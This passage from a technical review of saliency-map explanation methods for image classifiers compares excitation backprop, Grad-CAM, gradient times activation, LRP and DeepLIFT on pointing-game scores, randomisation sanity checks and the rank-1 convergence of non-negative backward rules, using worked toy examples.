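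The best-layer scores are also somewhat optimistic. Rebuffi and colleagues list separate best layers for all images and for difficult ones, and appear to have picked them using the test scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues had chosen their layers on held-out images. Picking layers by test score helps a method more when its accuracy varies a lot between layers. Rebuffi and colleagues published this comparison only for VOC07, so we don't know whether the gradient would also catch up on COCO, where contrast had helped VGG16 more.

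### Maximum or sum over channels

At an inner layer, each position has one derivative for every feature map, or channel, and these must become a single number. Write $g_k(x,y)$ for the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$. The two versions of the gradient in the table are

$$M_{\max}(x,y)=\max_k|g_k(x,y)|,\qquad M_{\text{sum}}(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x,y)$$

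Suppose the derivatives are 3, −3 and 1 at one position and 1, 1 and 1 at another. Taking the maximum at each position gives 3 and 1, so the map peaks at the first. Summing gives 1 and 3, which moves the peak to the second.

The rule for combining the gradient's channels matters little at the pixels, where there are only three channels, but it matters more in the last block of VGG16, which has 512. On all VGG16 images, c-MWP scores 4.5 points below the maximum version and 5.3 points above the sum version. A claim that excitation backprop is better or worse than "gradient saliency" therefore means little unless it specifies the layer and the rule for combining channels. The original paper's claim holds for the gradient at the pixels.

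### Multiplying the gradient by the activations

The strongest simple rival uses the activations as well as the derivatives:

$$G_c(x,y)=\sum_k A^k_{xy}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{xy}}$$

Rebuffi and colleagues call this the linear approximation. It estimates how much the class score would fall if all activations at that position dropped to zero, assuming the network responds linearly to that change.

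In the small zebra and elephant network, the derivatives of the zebra score are 3 at L and −1.5 at R, and both activations are 2. Multiplying each derivative by its activation gives the map $(6,\,-3)$, which adds up to the score of 3. The negative value correctly indicates that the elephant's location lowers the zebra score, but it overstates the effect. It implies that removing the elephant would raise the score from 3 to 6, but the score would rise only to 5, because neuron $h_3$ switches off partway and has no further effect.

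Like excitation backprop, this method gives no credit to an inactive neuron, but it uses negative weights in every layer and does no division as it passes credit back.

On ResNet-50, gradient times activation, Grad-CAM and c-MWP score 81.9, 82.3 and 82.2 percent on the difficult images, all in the last block. We should expect such similar scores because ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and a single output layer. In such a network, gradient times activation is the class activation map multiplied by a constant, and Grad-CAM and c-MWP produce close variants of the same map. The ResNet-50 results therefore provide little evidence about whether passing probabilities down through many layers is a good idea.

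VGG16 is a better test of that because it has fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the output. On VGG16, gradient times activation beats c-MWP by 4.3 points on all images and 7.5 on the difficult ones. The contrastive signal ignores negative weights in the fully connected layers except at the very top, so the result suggests that these weights help to locate the object. But the two methods also differ in normalisation, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

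Grad-CAM matches gradient times activation only at the last convolutional layer. At most of ResNet-50's earlier layers, it scores below the image-centre baseline. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM averaging derivatives over positions. An early feature map may respond to fur on both a cat and a dog. The derivatives could still distinguish the animals if they differed between the two places, but averaging gives both animals the same weight, so the map highlights both.

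### Combining several layers

Rebuffi and colleagues also merged maps from different layers, hoping to join the fine detail of early layers with the class information of later ones. If $m_j$ is the map from layer $j$ and $\gamma_j$ its weight, they used either a weighted sum or a weighted product:

$$M=\sum_j\gamma_j\,m_j\qquad\text{or}\qquad M=\prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$$

When the maps from different layers are multiplied together, a place stays bright only if it is reasonably bright in every layer with a large weight. The tests used four sets of weights: equal weights, weights that grow steadily with depth, weights based on how much a layer's activations vary between images, and weights based on how well a simple classifier can recognise the classes from that layer.

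With the best combination, gradient times activation rose to 91.2 percent on all ResNet-50 images and 83.8 percent on the difficult ones, and to 86.9 and 77.4 percent on VGG16. These were the highest scores in the comparison. The contrastive map fell to 88.6 percent on all ResNet-50 images and stayed at 82.2 percent on the difficult ones. On VGG16 it lost about 4 points on all images and 2 on the difficult ones.

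Combining layers can also make results worse. According to the supplement, weighting the product by classification accuracy improved gradient times activation by 2.9 points on the difficult VGG16 images, but weighting it by variation between images lowered it by 6.8 points.

### One pixel decides

All these pointing scores depend only on the location of each map's maximum. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) gives examples of what this misses. In one pair of images, both maps score a hit, but the map for "zebra" has 61.6 percent of its total value on the zebra, while the map for "person" has only 14.7 percent on the person. In another pair, the peaks fall just outside a horse and a boat and count as misses, although more than half of each map lies on the right object.

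Details of the scoring can also change which method scores best. When several pixels shared the highest value, Fong and Vedaldi averaged their positions. With two equal peaks on two zebras, the average would fall between the animals and could count as a miss. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the opposite problem. A method that gives whole patches the same value scored best because any pixel in the top patch could count as the hit. It lost its lead when one pixel was drawn at random.

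The tolerance around each object is another such choice, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic (2026)* still uses the 15-pixel margin from 2016.

### Pointing at the object for the wrong reason

A high localization score shows that a map marks an object where people say it is. *Sparks of Explainability (2025)* therefore classes the pointing game as a test of plausibility. The game tests the explanation itself only if the classifier used the object and nothing else.

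We often can't assume that a classifier relies on the object rather than its background. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and that detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

A map can even score a hit by highlighting a region that does not support the class. In one photograph, the contrastive map for the truck class highlighted the truck's back bumper, which would count as a hit. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring the region found by their own method lowered the probability sharply. The pointing game wouldn't detect such cases, and one photograph can't show how common they are.

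The CLEVR-XAI test reduces the problem by controlling what the network can use. The network answers questions, such as what colour a particular object is, about computer renderings of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The background contains no useful information, and the question determines which objects matter. The test measures the share of each map's total that lies on those objects. The paper compares ten explanation methods this way, and some of its results contradict earlier comparisons. These scores are better evidence about an explanation than pointing scores, but they come from artificial scenes and a network designed for answering questions.

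### Measuring the whole map

The Weighting Game applies the same kind of measure to photographs. With $S_{xy}$ for the saliency map and $D_{xy}$ equal to one on the object (slightly enlarged) and zero elsewhere, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{x,y}S_{xy}D_{xy}}{\sum_{x,y}S_{xy}}$$

This score suits excitation backprop particularly well because, for an MWP map that has lost no probability, it is the chance that the random walk crosses the chosen layer inside the object. In the small network, the plain zebra map scores 0.75 and the contrastive map scores 1, but both would be hits in the pointing game.

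Raatikainen and Rahtu did not test excitation backprop, but their results show that the pointing game and the share of the map on the object can rank methods differently. Among six methods on ResNet-50, guided backprop had the lowest pointing score, 25.9 percent, but the third-highest share on the object, 24.5 percent. Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, had a higher pointing score, 29.8 percent, but a smaller share on the object, 20.4 percent. We therefore can't infer from the pointing scores how c-MWP and the gradient would compare on the share of the map on the object.

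*Explaining What Machines See (2025)* describes the energy-based pointing game, a mass-based measure that uses boxes, as a frequent choice in recent studies. *How to Probe (2025)* uses it together with the grid pointing game, which joins several single-class images into one and checks whether the map for a class falls in that class's cell. A uniform map scores only 25 percent on a grid of four, and each object's usual background stays in its own cell. The remaining weakness is that a network may treat such a grid differently from an ordinary photograph.

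Excitation backprop seldom appears in the newest comparisons. *Playing the Network Backward* includes results for relatives of the $z^+$ rule, but the exact relevance propagation rule in its main comparison has $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, so it also uses negative contributions. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested other methods on explanations of why a classifier chose one class over another. They removed the highlighted pixels and measured how the gap between the two classes' probabilities changed. This test would suit the contrastive map better than the pointing game does, because a peak on the zebra doesn't show whether that part of the image favours "zebra" over "elephant".

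## How much do the maps depend on the class and on the trained weights?

A map that explains a class score should change when we pick a different class or replace the weights that produced the score. In VGG16, plain excitation backprop gives nearly the same map for the most likely class as for the least likely one. Contrastive maps depend on the class, but the differences they rely on shrink as the signal passes down through the layers.

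### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by making a map with a trained network, replacing the weights in some layers with random numbers, and making the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network had learned in those layers.

They randomised the weights in two ways. The cascading version started at the output layer and randomised one more block of layers at each step, until the whole network was random. The other version randomised a single layer and left the rest trained. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and some smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

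Their measures included rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backprop failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical for the early layers. But in their own test, guided backprop's map still didn't change when they randomised the last layer, so the failure there was real.

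Multiplying the pixels by their gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks, and the rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, it dropped to about zero almost immediately. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A map can therefore look convincing without containing any information about the classifier.

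That study did not test excitation backprop. Two years later, Sixt and colleagues tested its backward rule, which they called the $z^+$ rule, and explained mathematically why the rule fails.

### Why different classes end up with the same map

Excitation backprop multiplies the top-down signal by one matrix per layer. Each row of a matrix shows how one neuron divides its probability among its children, so no entry is negative, and each row adds up to one unless the neuron passes nothing on. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices turns every starting signal into the same pattern.

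The effect is easy to see with two neurons per layer. Suppose that every layer has the matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

and that the signal starts at $(1,0)$ for class A and at $(0,1)$ for class B.

| Layers passed | Signal for class A | Signal for class B | Difference at each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 |
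| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.25 |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) | 0.031 |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) | 0.001 |

The difference halves at each layer. After ten layers, both classes have almost exactly the map $(0.5,0.5)$.

With one layer, every possible output is a mixture of the two rows of $M$. If we draw the rows as arrows from the origin, they are 53 degrees apart, and all the outputs lie in the cone between them. A second layer restricts the mixtures, which narrows the cone to 28 degrees. With ten layers, the cone is about 0.1 degrees wide.

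No layer can widen the cone again, because a mixture of rows in non-negative proportions always lies between those rows. A matrix with negative entries could subtract one row from another and produce a result outside the cone. This is why an ordinary gradient, which multiplies by signed weights, doesn't converge in the same way.

A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank 1, so Sixt and colleagues describe the effect as convergence to a rank-1 matrix. Write $B_1$ for the matrix of the lowest layer, $B_2$ for the one above it, and so on. Their theorem says that, as the number of layers $n$ grows,

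$$B_n\cdots B_2B_1\;\to\;\gamma\,c$$

where $\gamma$ is a column vector and $c$ is a row vector. A starting signal $v$ then produces $v\gamma c$. Since $v\gamma$ is a single number, the signal can only rescale the pattern $c$, and rescaling makes no difference to a heat map.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem requires the matrices to be non-negative, to have a bounded size and to approach a limit as the number of layers grows. In that limit, no row may consist only of zeros, and no two rows may be orthogonal. (Sixt and colleagues state these conditions for columns, because they write the signal as a column vector.)

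Two non-negative rows are orthogonal only if they have no positive entry in the same place. In a network, this means that two neurons have no child to which both pass probability. If a network consisted of two halves with no connections between them, a signal that started in one half would never reach the other, so classes in different halves would keep different maps at any depth.

The proof tracks the largest angle between any two rows of the product. Adding a layer can't increase this angle, so its cosine never decreases, and it can't go above 1. The cosine can't settle below 1, because the conditions would still force it to keep growing by at least a fixed factor, so the angle must shrink to zero.

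Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated this convergence with random matrices based on the layer sizes of VGG16. The rows of non-negative products aligned exponentially fast, and after seven matrices they were identical to within numerical precision. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the alignment only slightly.

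Fully connected layers satisfy the conditions because their neurons all take input from the whole layer below, so any two usually share many active inputs. Convolutional layers mix the signal more slowly. With a 1 by 1 filter, neurons at different positions share no inputs, so their rows are orthogonal. The signal then converges only within each position, where the mix of features becomes the same for every class but the total probability doesn't change.

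With 3 by 3 filters, neighbouring positions share some children, and probability gradually spreads sideways. Mixing across a large feature map takes many layers, but on the 7 by 7 maps near the end of ResNet-50, three layers with 3 by 3 filters can carry a signal from the centre to every edge.

### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 ImageNet validation images with VGG16 and ResNet-50. They ran the $z^+$ rule, as layer-wise relevance propagation with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, all the way down to the pixels.

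One test compared each image's map for the true class with its map for a class picked at random. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the $z^+$ rule and the other rules that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. In one VGG16 example, the sum of the absolute differences between the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" was 0.000371, after both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1.

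They also repeated the check while replacing the weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The $z^+$ maps stayed almost the same even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized. Sometimes the whole map changed sign, which can happen in relevance propagation because it starts from the class score, and random weights can make that score negative. They also tested the inverted map to allow for this. Excitation backprop starts from a probability of one, so its maps can't change sign.

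In a third test, Sixt and colleagues left the weights unchanged and replaced the backward signal with random vectors. They sent two vectors down from the top of the network and measured the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. A cosine of 1 means that the two signals have become the same apart from their size. The test used five random vectors for each image, or 1,000 in all.

Nearly all the modified backward rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The exceptions included DeepLIFT, which also sends negative signals back. The $z^+$ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median cosine above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers.

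In convolutional layers, the cosine was calculated separately at each position. A value near 1 therefore shows that the mix of features at a position no longer depends on the starting signal, but the amount of signal there could still vary. This matters for excitation backprop because its maps add up the features at each position and show only the amount.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem because most ImageNet pictures contain one kind of object. If a picture contains only a dog, a map that ignores the class can still highlight the dog.

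### The most likely class against the least likely

Rebuffi and colleagues tested excitation backprop itself, at several layers instead of only at the pixels. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and used VGG16 to make two maps of each, one for the class with the highest predicted probability and one for the class with the lowest. They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps.

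For plain excitation backprop, the correlation between the maps for the most likely and least likely classes was close to 1 at every layer, which means the two maps rank the places in the image in almost the same order. In one image, these classes were a corgi and a black widow spider.

Contrastive maps had the correlation closest to zero of all the methods. Rebuffi and colleagues consider zero the best result because the least likely class is normally absent from the image, so its map should be uninformative. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation had negative correlations, so places that ranked high for one class tended to rank low for the other.

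A negative correlation can be correct. In the small zebra and elephant network, the zebra's location raises the zebra score and lowers the elephant score, so the two signed maps should be opposites. But two maps of random noise would also have a correlation near zero, so the correlation test can't show that contrastive maps highlight the right places. The pointing game is better evidence for that. The correlation test is still good evidence that plain maps depend too little on the class.

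Williamson and colleagues found nearly identical maps for different classes even with Grad-CAM, which uses signed gradients. They measured how much the highest-ranked parts of each pair of maps overlapped. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the negative correlation that Rebuffi and colleagues found, since the two tests use different measures and different pairs of classes.

### Does contrast solve the problem?

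Zhang and colleagues introduced the contrastive version because plain maps for different classes were too similar. Sixt and colleagues agree that this version makes the maps depend more on the class, but say that the convergence remains. They predict that adding more fully connected layers would make contrastive maps insensitive to the class again.

Both claims can be true, because the contrastive signal adds up to zero. Let $P$ be the product of all the matrices below the output layer, and suppose that no probability gets lost, so each of its rows adds up to one. If the product has nearly converged, we can write it as

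$$P=\mathbf 1c+E$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, $c$ is the row that all the rows approach, and $E$ is a small remainder. Let $p$ be the distribution that the class sends to the layer below the output, and $\bar p$ the distribution from its dual unit. The plain map and the contrastive map (before truncation) are

$$pP=c+pE,\qquad (p-\bar p)P=(p-\bar p)E$$

The plain map is the common pattern $c$ plus a small part that depends on the class. In the contrastive map, $c$ cancels exactly because the entries of $p-\bar p$ add up to zero, so only the class-dependent part is left. Rescaling the map for display makes this part visible, however small it has become. In the two-neuron example, a contrastive signal of $(1,-1)$ shrinks to about $(0.001,-0.001)$ after ten layers, and dividing by the largest value gives $(1,-1)$ again.

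But $E$ can lose information too. With only two neurons, a signal that adds up to zero can point in just two directions, so there is little to lose. With three neurons we can see what happens. Suppose that every layer has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25&0\\0.25&0.5&0.25\\0&0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

and that the contrastive signals of two classes start at $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$. The first signal has its peak at the first neuron and the second at the middle one. Both contain the pattern $(1,0,-1)$, which keeps 75 percent of its size at each layer. They differ only in the pattern $(1,-2,1)$, which keeps 25 percent.

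After two layers, the second signal is $(0.25,\,0.0625,\,-0.3125)$, so its peak has moved to the first neuron. After ten, both signals are about $(0.028,\,0,\,-0.028)$, so the two classes have the same contrastive map, even after the negative values are truncated. A third class whose signal started as the reverse of the first would still get a different map, with its peak at the last neuron.

Contrast removes the pattern that all classes share, but the signals still lose detail as they pass down through the layers. In a deep enough network, most contrastive maps would resemble either one pattern or its reverse. The cancellation is also less exact when probability is lost at dead ends, because the rows of $P$ then have different sums and some of the common pattern can return.

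In VGG16, which has three fully connected layers, the remaining signal evidently still distinguishes many objects. Its contrastive maps scored about 10 points higher than its plain maps on the difficult VOC07 images in the 2019 pointing game, and a similar method by Gu and colleagues picked out different animals for different neurons, even at the pixel level.

The vectors in the random-vector test don't normally add up to zero, so they contain some of the common pattern, which dominates after enough layers. The test therefore doesn't measure how fast contrastive maps converge. Two vectors that each added up to zero would test this better.

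### Stopping partway down

Zhang and colleagues normally take their maps from a layer inside the network, which shortens the product. In the two-neuron example, the difference between the classes would be 0.25 after two layers and 0.001 after ten. Sixt and colleagues' results at the pixels may therefore overstate the problem for excitation backprop as people use it.

How much stopping early helps depends on where the mixing happens. In VGG16, even the last convolutional layer lies below all three fully connected layers, and Rebuffi and colleagues found correlations near 1 there too. Stopping early therefore isn't enough to make plain VGG16 maps depend on the class.

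GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have only average pooling and one fully connected layer above their last feature maps, so we expect their plain maps to keep more information about the class. Pointing scores are consistent with this. In the 2019 tests, plain maps hit 70.8 percent of the difficult VOC07 targets on ResNet-50, about 14 points more than on VGG16, though the two networks differ in many other ways. Maps that ignored the class altogether would be unlikely to score this high, because a single point can't lie on two separate objects.

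Plain maps for different classes overlap somewhat after even one layer, and the overlap grows with depth. If half of a layer's features had positive weights to each class, and the signs for different classes were independent, half of the features that raise one class's score would also raise the score of any other given class. A plain map would credit these shared features for both classes.

### Is the randomisation check fair?

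Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a good explanation shouldn't change completely when the top layers become random. They began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. Guided backprop and several versions of relevance propagation did poorly on the randomisation check, but when the researchers blurred the regions each map ranked highest, these methods were clearly better than gradient methods at finding the regions that mattered to the classifier.

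Part of the explanation is that noise does well on the randomisation check. For two map patches $A$ and $B$ with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $C_2$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C_2=0.01$, a covariance of 0.9 gives 0.90, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Two maps of unrelated noise therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps them to pass.

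Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no classifier built on top of them can use it, and a correct map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, where every strong input is at least ten times as large as any weak one. They calculate that, with random weights, the weak inputs have at most about a 3 percent chance of matching a positive total contribution from the strong ones.

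They conclude that the check can show whether randomizing the weights changes a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They still accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task. It uses images with several objects, where the task determines which object matters. For example, one network has to name a digit and another a shape. Guided backprop highlighted the right object in the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed this version of the check.

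These objections weaken the check with random weights more than they weaken the comparison between classes. Switching from "cat" to "spaniel" leaves every weight in the network unchanged, and an explanation should be able to show that the evidence for each class is in a different place. Some similarity between the maps is reasonable, since an empty background is irrelevant to both animals. But near-identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture remain a serious problem for the plain method.

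The final heat map may also not show changes in how the signal reaches it. *Playing the Network Backward* compares whole distributions of routes through a network and finds that these distributions can distinguish trained weights from random ones even when the heat maps look alike.

### Maps that resemble the image

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer another explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that the $z^+$ rule, guided backprop and similar methods produce maps that line up with the network's input, whether or not its weights are trained.

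In a layer with many neurons, random weight vectors are spread about evenly over all directions. A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only when its weight vector is less than 90 degrees from the input. The weight vectors of the active neurons therefore add up to a vector that points in roughly the same direction as the input, because their components perpendicular to it cancel. A rule that discards negative signals keeps this sum largely intact. A gradient adds some of the vectors with a minus sign, so the sum loses much of its resemblance to the input.

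Zheng and colleagues tested this by switching VGG16's layers from the ordinary gradient to one of these rules, one layer at a time from the top. The more layers they switched, the more the result resembled the input image. The resemblance was stronger with random weights than with trained ones, as their theory predicts. With trained weights, the result lost background details such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of the bird.

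They think this account fits the evidence better than rank-1 convergence, partly because it also covers guided backprop, which doesn't multiply non-negative matrices. Their other reason is that the maps changed a great deal when they deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25 percent of the inputs in fully connected layers. They take the rank-1 theorem to imply that no change to the top layers should matter.

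The deletion experiment shows that some changes in the upper layers alter the maps. It is not a clean test of that theorem, though, because removing nearly all the connections can leave neurons with no children in common or no children at all, and the theorem excludes both cases.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether strong activations explain the results. They started the backward pass from only the strongest 10 percent of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest 10 percent of the nonzero ones. The two maps were clearly different when the pass started from lower layers, but the difference disappeared when it started from higher layers. They conclude that large activations aren't the deciding factor. For the $z^+$ rule, this also fits rank-1 convergence, in which a long product of non-negative matrices gives the same pattern for any starting signal.

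## What does the winner-take-all assumption discard, and can it be restored?

Excitation backprop sends only positive shares backward, and these can't cancel, so non-contrastive maps for different classes become more alike as the shares pass back through the network. Leaving out negative shares also changes what a map shows in a network with only one hidden layer, where the maps have barely begun to converge.

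Excitation backprop loses information by excluding every negative weight and by dividing the remaining contributions by their sum. Despite the name "winner-take-all", only max pooling keeps a single winner. Elsewhere, the marginal winning probability (MWP) of Zhang and colleagues averages over every possible draw, so an input that usually loses still gets credit for the times it would win.

### Evidence against the class

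In the zebra and elephant network, six routes lead from the two image locations to the zebra score. All the hidden neurons are active and the biases are zero, so each route contributes the product of its two weights and the activation at its starting location, which is 2.

| Route to "zebra" | Weights | Contribution to the score | Share in the MWP map | Share in the c-MWP map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
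| L through $h_1$ | 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L through $h_2$ | 1, 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L through $h_3$ | −0.5, −1 | 1 | – | – |
| R through $h_1$ | 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R through $h_2$ | −0.5, 2 | −2 | – | – |
| R through $h_3$ | 1, −1 | −2 | – | −1 |

The contributions add up to 6 from L and −3 from R, the elephant's location. Each total is twice the corresponding gradient (3 for L and −1.5 for R). The MWP map still gives R a positive value, 0.25, because it leaves out both of R's negative routes.

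The contrastive map includes one of them, but truncation turns the resulting −0.75 into zero. So in the finished map, an elephant that lowers the zebra score looks the same as a patch of sky that has no effect on it.

### Support through a suppressed rival

The route from L through $h_3$ has two negative weights. Activity at L, the zebra's location, inhibits $h_3$. Because $h_3$ inhibits "zebra", this raises the "zebra" score. The route contributes 0.5 to the total gradient of 3 at L.

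If the activation at L drops to zero, the zebra score falls from 3 to −1. One of those four points is lost because $h_3$ rises from 1 to 2 when L no longer inhibits it.

Neither version of excitation backprop follows this route. The plain version excludes $h_3$ at the top. The contrastive version reaches $h_3$ through the dual unit, but from there it follows only positive weights, which lead to R.

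Zhang and colleagues exclude negative weights because an input with such a weight always inhibits its parent. It does inhibit the parent, but its effect on the class depends on the signs of all the weights along the route. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that, with non-negative inputs, a route through active neurons raises the output if it contains an even number of negative weights and lowers it if the number is odd. In the example, the even routes contribute 7 and the odd ones −4.

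In deeper networks, excitation backprop leaves out far more routes. Suppose a network has ten layers of weights, half of them negative, with the signs independent. Half of all routes then have an even number of negative weights, but only one in 1,024 has none. The plain method follows only these all-positive routes. Contrast adds another one in 1,024, the routes whose only negative weight is at the output. Routes differ greatly in strength, so these fractions of routes aren't fractions of the score.

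### The size of the score

Suppose we add a third class to the network, with weights of 1, −3 and −3 from the hidden neurons. Its score is $2-3-3=-4$, but all the probability goes through $h_1$, and the map is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. A class with weights of 1, 0 and 0 would score 2 and get the same map.

The contrastive map is blank in the first case, and it would stay blank even if the first weight rose from 1 to 10 and the score rose to 14.

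Starting from the score, as relevance propagation does, would correctly give the third class $(-2,\,-2)$. But the map for "zebra" would still be positive at the elephant's location, because multiplying the whole map by one number can't restore signs that differ from one location to another.

### Biases and inputs that only work together

A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1.5)$ has an activation of 0.5 when both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves a total of −0.5 and switches the neuron off. Excitation backprop ignores the bias and gives each input half of the probability, which wrongly suggests that each is responsible for half of the activation.

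Without the bias, the activation would be 2, and removing one input would halve it, but the shares would still be 0.5 and 0.5. So the map is the same whether the neuron needs both inputs together or adds them up.

Adding negative values to the map would not fix this. Removing $x_1$, $x_2$, or both lowers the activation by the same amount, 0.5. Two numbers that add up to the activation can't match both individual effects, because those effects add up to 1. To detect that a neuron needs both inputs, we have to remove them separately and together and compare the results.

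### What the restriction gains

Non-negative shares lie between zero and one, so a small change in the image can't turn them into huge values of opposite sign, as can happen when a signed rule divides by a total close to zero. They also put the class map and the dual map on a common scale, which the contrastive version requires.

Discarding opposing evidence does little harm if there is hardly any, but it is more of a problem in a photograph with two animals. Sixt and colleagues mention work that used the $z^+$ rule to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They think the rule might be adequate there because local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and because the disease affects the whole brain, leaving no conflicting evidence in the scans.

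Gradient saliency doesn't fully account for the score either. Its usual form drops the sign, and even the signed gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Multiplying the gradient by the activations predicts that removing the zebra would lower the zebra score by 6, but the score actually falls by 4.

The gradient can also miss an effect altogether. With both inputs again at 1, the output $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ is 1, and it would drop to zero if both inputs were set to zero. But the ReLU is inactive, so the gradient is zero for both inputs. Excitation backprop also gives an empty map, because the only unit feeding the output is inactive and has a negative weight.

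### Letting negative relevance through

When $\beta$ is above zero, the $\alpha\beta$ rules of relevance propagation restore part of what the $z^+$ rule leaves out, because they subtract negative shares from the positive ones. The most common setting with $\beta$ above zero is $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$.

If "zebra" starts with a relevance of 1, this choice gives the hidden neurons $(1,\,1,\,-1)$. One layer down, L receives 1 from $h_1$, 2 from $h_2$ and 1 from $h_3$. The last value is positive because a negative share of a negative relevance is positive. R receives 1, −1 and −2. The result is

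$$(L,\,R)=(1+2+1,\;1-1-2)=(4,\,-2)$$

The map now shows the elephant as evidence against "zebra", and L receives a positive contribution for suppressing $h_3$. The values add up to 2 instead of 1 because $h_1$ has no negative inputs to balance its doubled positive shares.

However, signed rules can amplify the signal. A neuron with inputs of both signs passes on up to $\alpha+\beta$ times its relevance in absolute value, while the net amount stays the same. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, that is up to 3 times per layer, or about 59,000 times over ten layers. Much of this cancels in practice, but the result can be a small difference between large numbers.

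Sixt and colleagues found that moderate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't prevent maps for different classes from converging. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, two random starting signals still reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, convergence was weaker on VGG16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Large enough values prevented convergence, but the maps became noisy.

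A simple case shows how both problems can arise. Suppose that a feature map has two places with several neurons each. Every neuron gets 60 percent of its positive input from its own place and 40 percent from the other, and its negative input comes equally from both. The rule then divides a relevance of 1 as follows:

| $\alpha,\ \beta$ | To its own place | To the other place | Difference between the places after ten layers |
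|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0000001 |
| 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 5, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 9 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1,024 |

With $\alpha=2$, the negative shares are too small to make either value negative, so the two places still become almost indistinguishable. With $\alpha=10$, the difference between them doubles at every layer, as does any accidental difference. The values of $\alpha$ at which a real network changes from one behaviour to the other depend on its weights.

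Some users apply different rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues divided relevance in proportion to signed contributions in the fully connected layers and used an $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutional ones. When Sixt and colleagues tested this combination on VGG16, randomising the weights changed the maps, but mainly in how bright each region was. The finer structure stayed the same because the signal still converged within the convolutional layers.

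### DeepLIFT and the mixing of signs

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) explains the difference between a network's scores for an image and for a reference, such as an all-zero image or a blurred copy of the original. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input, so it can account for neurons that switch on or off between the two inputs.

We can use the image without the elephant as the reference. The zebra score is 5 in the reference and 3 in the full image, a difference of −2. Only R has changed, from 0 to 2. This adds 1 to the score through $h_1$ and subtracts 2 through $h_2$. The total at $h_3$ rises from −1 to 1, but its activation rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's simpler rule for ReLUs, called Rescale, therefore halves the effect through $h_3$, from −2 to −1. The sum for R is $1-2-1=-2$, which equals the elephant's effect on the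 score, whereas gradient times activation gave −3.

DeepLIFT also handles the output $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, for which the gradient was zero. With a reference of zero, it assigns 0.5 to each input. For the neuron that needs both of its inputs, it assigns 0.25 to each. These scores add up to the correct activation but still don't show that the neuron needs both inputs.

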